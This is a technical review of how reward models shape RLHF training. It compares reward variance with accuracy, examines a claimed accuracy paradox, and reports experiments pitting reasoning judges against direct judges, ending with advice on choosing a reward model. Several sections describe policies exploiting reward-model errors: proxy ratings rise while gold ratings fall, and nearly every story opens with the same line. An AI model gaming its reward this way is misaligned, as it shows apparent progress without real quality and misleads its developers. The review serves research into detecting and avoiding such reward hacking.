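Multiplying X's scores by 25 would fix the problem in this example, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Variance can still be low after this rescaling. Most of a reward model's range may separate readable answers from gibberish, in which case a policy that never writes gibberish gets scores that differ only slightly. GRPO would also enlarge those differences, along with any noise in them, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. The main experiments used RLOO, which does not divide by it.

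A second theorem shows that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a language model arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train it quickly if it scores a single excellent response far above the rest. The proof assumes that each complete response has its own logit, which isn't true of real language models, and the fast reward model is artificial. Razin and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't mean accurate reward models are bad for training. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a language model quickly and others slowly.

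Variance also depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to an excellent answer A, and another only to an equally good answer B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B can learn from the first reward model but gets almost no signal from the second. The reverse holds for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never A. No single ranking of reward models is therefore right for every policy.

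### Testing variance against accuracy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a language model, using an existing reward model to provide the gold scores. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from other models. They also built one with perfect accuracy and low variance by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order.

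| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold judge itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, the policy's gold reward rose faster with one of the learned reward models than with the gold judge. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall as the policy exploited their errors. A high-variance reward model can therefore give better results in a short run but worse results in a long one.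 Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to change less in reaching a given gold reward.

After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and 0.94 for an average of the two. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. The high correlation for the average makes sense because variance affects how quickly the proxy reward rises, and accuracy affects how much of that rise carries over to the gold reward.

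They also trained several language models against four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. RM-Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the gold reward. Larger reward models didn't always score higher on RewardBench. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 90.9, while an 8-billion-parameter one from another family scored 74.5.

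Variance doesn't matter for best-of-n sampling, where a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always the best choice. In the toy example, using either model X or model Y would return the good answer whenever it is among the samples. If it is missing, only Y would rank the poor answer above the fair one.

### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They used T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by stopping each reward model's training at different points, which gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then trained policies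 with PPO and stopped any run in which the policy moved too far from where it started.

Reward models in the middle of these ranges produced the best policies for all three qualities and all three sizes of T5. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted and that moderately accurate ones let the policy explore more varied answers.

The evidence for a paradox is weak, mainly because of the judges. Three other reward models scored the finished policies, and their accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% were close to those of the most accurate reward models under test. Judges that are wrong on 22% to 30% of test cases may favour some answers for reasons other than quality, so a policy they score highly isn't necessarily better. No people compared the answers. With many checkpoints, the winner is also likely to come from the middle of the accuracy range by chance.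 If eight checkpoints trained equally good policies and only chance separated their results, the most accurate would come first one time in eight.

Reward variance might explain part of the result, but not all of it. The most useful reward model gave more variable scores than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality. Even the "highly accurate" models were wrong at least 23% of the time, so the study can't show that accuracy becomes harmful at some high level. It also didn't vary the size or design of the reward models.

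### Judges that reason and judges that answer at once

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports a much larger comparison on creative writing. The reward models were generative judges that compared two stories written for the same prompt. Reasoning judges wrote out their thinking before giving a verdict, while direct judges gave only the verdict. Both kinds were built on Qwen3 models in five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

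A 32-billion-parameter direct judge served as the gold standard. It was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes treated as the better one, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. It then relabelled other pairs of human-written stories as training data for the smaller judges. The direct judges were trained to imitate its verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching the same verdict without constraining their reasoning.

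On the fixed test set, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than non-reasoning judges did at every size. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%.

The researchers then used the judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. The researchers dropped pairs for which the two verdicts contradicted each other. Every ten training steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with others, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The table shows the lead of the policy trained with a direct judge over the one trained with a reasoning judge, each measured at its peak.

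| Policy size | Judge size | Lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the direct judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals account for which comparisons were in the data but not for variation between training runs, because each policy was trained only once.

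Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling by an average of 130 points from their peak to the end of the run, compared with 60 for policies trained by direct judges. In a separate comparison, the gold judge's rating of one policy trained by a reasoning judge fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the rating from the judge that trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. A policy trained by a reasoning judge with no special training ended with a higher gold rating, 542.

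Larger policies started getting worse earlier in training under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the run ended. Gao and colleagues found no such effect, but they compared only two policy sizes and used a different training method.

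Larger judges generally gave better results, both for direct judges and for reasoning judges. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the direct judge from 4 to 8 and then 14 billion parameters raised the average of the five best ratings from 1,467 to 1,513 and 1,630. Ratings therefore kept improving even when the judge was already much larger than the policy. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, 1,488 to 1,437.

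The most accurate version of a judge didn't always train the best policy either. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version saved after 250 steps trained a better policy than the one saved after 300 steps, although it agreed with the gold judge on fewer test pairs (79.2% versus 82.3%).

### What could explain the reversal

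Two judges with the same accuracy can train different policies, because errors matter more on some pairs than on others. Suppose two judges each score 80% on the fixed test of human-written stories. One makes its mistakes on near ties, in no particular direction, so they largely cancel. The other always prefers a story that opens with a description of the weather. Online DPO will make such openings more common, and the policy will soon write them in almost every story.

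The reasoning judges may be more prone to the second kind of error. GRPO rewarded only the verdict, so a judge could learn poor reasoning that reached the right verdicts on human stories but failed on the policy's stories. Raychev and colleagues offer this as an untested hypothesis. One possible remedy is to align a reward model's reasoning as well as its verdicts, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to do in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, but the October study didn't test their method.

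The direct judges learned by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show whether the reasoning or the training method caused the harm. A fairer test would train both kinds of judge in the same way.

A more serious problem is that the gold judge is itself a direct judge, built on the same model family as all the other judges and trained by the same method as the direct ones. The direct judges may therefore share its quirks, in which case a policy trained by one of them would get higher ratings without writing better stories. Raychev and colleagues checked this by having a different 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred the direct judges' policies in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with a margin of error from 42% to 63%. This is no clear preference, so the check doesn't refute the main result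 but gives it little support.

The highly rated stories were also repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with a direct judge began with the same line. A reader would notice this after a few stories, but a judge that is given only two stories at a time can't detect it. This failure would remain even if the judge ranked every pair exactly as people do.

The finding that larger judges help may also reflect shared quirks, since a larger direct judge may reproduce the gold judge's errors more closely. But this finding has better support from other work. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the larger reward models did better on mathematics problems, where answers are either right or wrong.

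### Choosing a size and a checkpoint

A developer choosing a size should compare reward models from one family, trained on the same comparisons, and expect the larger one to train a better language model unless a trial shows otherwise. A larger reward model does not make up for an unsuitable base model, as the Qwen3 result shows, and money may be better spent on more comparisons. Multiplying the number of comparisons by ten improves accuracy about twice as much as multiplying the parameters by ten, according to the formula of Bai and colleagues.

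Compute limits how large the reward model can be. Roughly, writing a response takes one pass through the policy, learning from it takes the equivalent of three more, and scoring it takes one pass through the reward model. For each token, that is 32 units of work for an 8-billion-parameter policy, plus 7 for a 7-billion-parameter reward model or 72 for a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model would account for more than two-thirds of the total. Its share is smaller if the policy reasons at length and the reward model scores only the final answer, as in *Nemotron-Cascade*. If three-quarters of the text is reasoning, scoring with the larger model takes an average of 18 units per token instead of 72.

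A developer limited to a small reward model can use the stabilising techniques and watch response length, which rose when the policy exploited NVIDIA's smallest reward model. With a large reward model, NVIDIA's developers recommend adding the techniques only if training shows signs of instability.

Accuracy tests are still useful for rejecting bad reward models. NVIDIA's developers found that low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, but that above about 90%, differences in score barely predicted which reward model would train the best policy. A test on the policy's own responses is more informative. One of Anthropic's reward models was right on 74% of comparisons between responses from early models but only 67% of those from models that had already been trained against a reward model, because good responses are harder to tell apart. Developers can use the same responses to measure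 how widely the reward model's scores vary for a single prompt, with almost no extra work.

To make the final choice, a developer should run a trial that trains a policy against each of the most promising reward model checkpoints and compares the results. The trial should be about as long as the planned run, or at least long enough to show a decline, since a reward model that leads early can fall behind later. People should judge the results if possible. If a language model has to do it, one from a different family is less likely to share the reward model's errors. The judge should see many responses from the same policy together, because it could otherwise miss repetition across them, such as the same opening line in nearly every story. The trial should be repeated for each new starting policy, since the best reward model can differ from one policy to the next.
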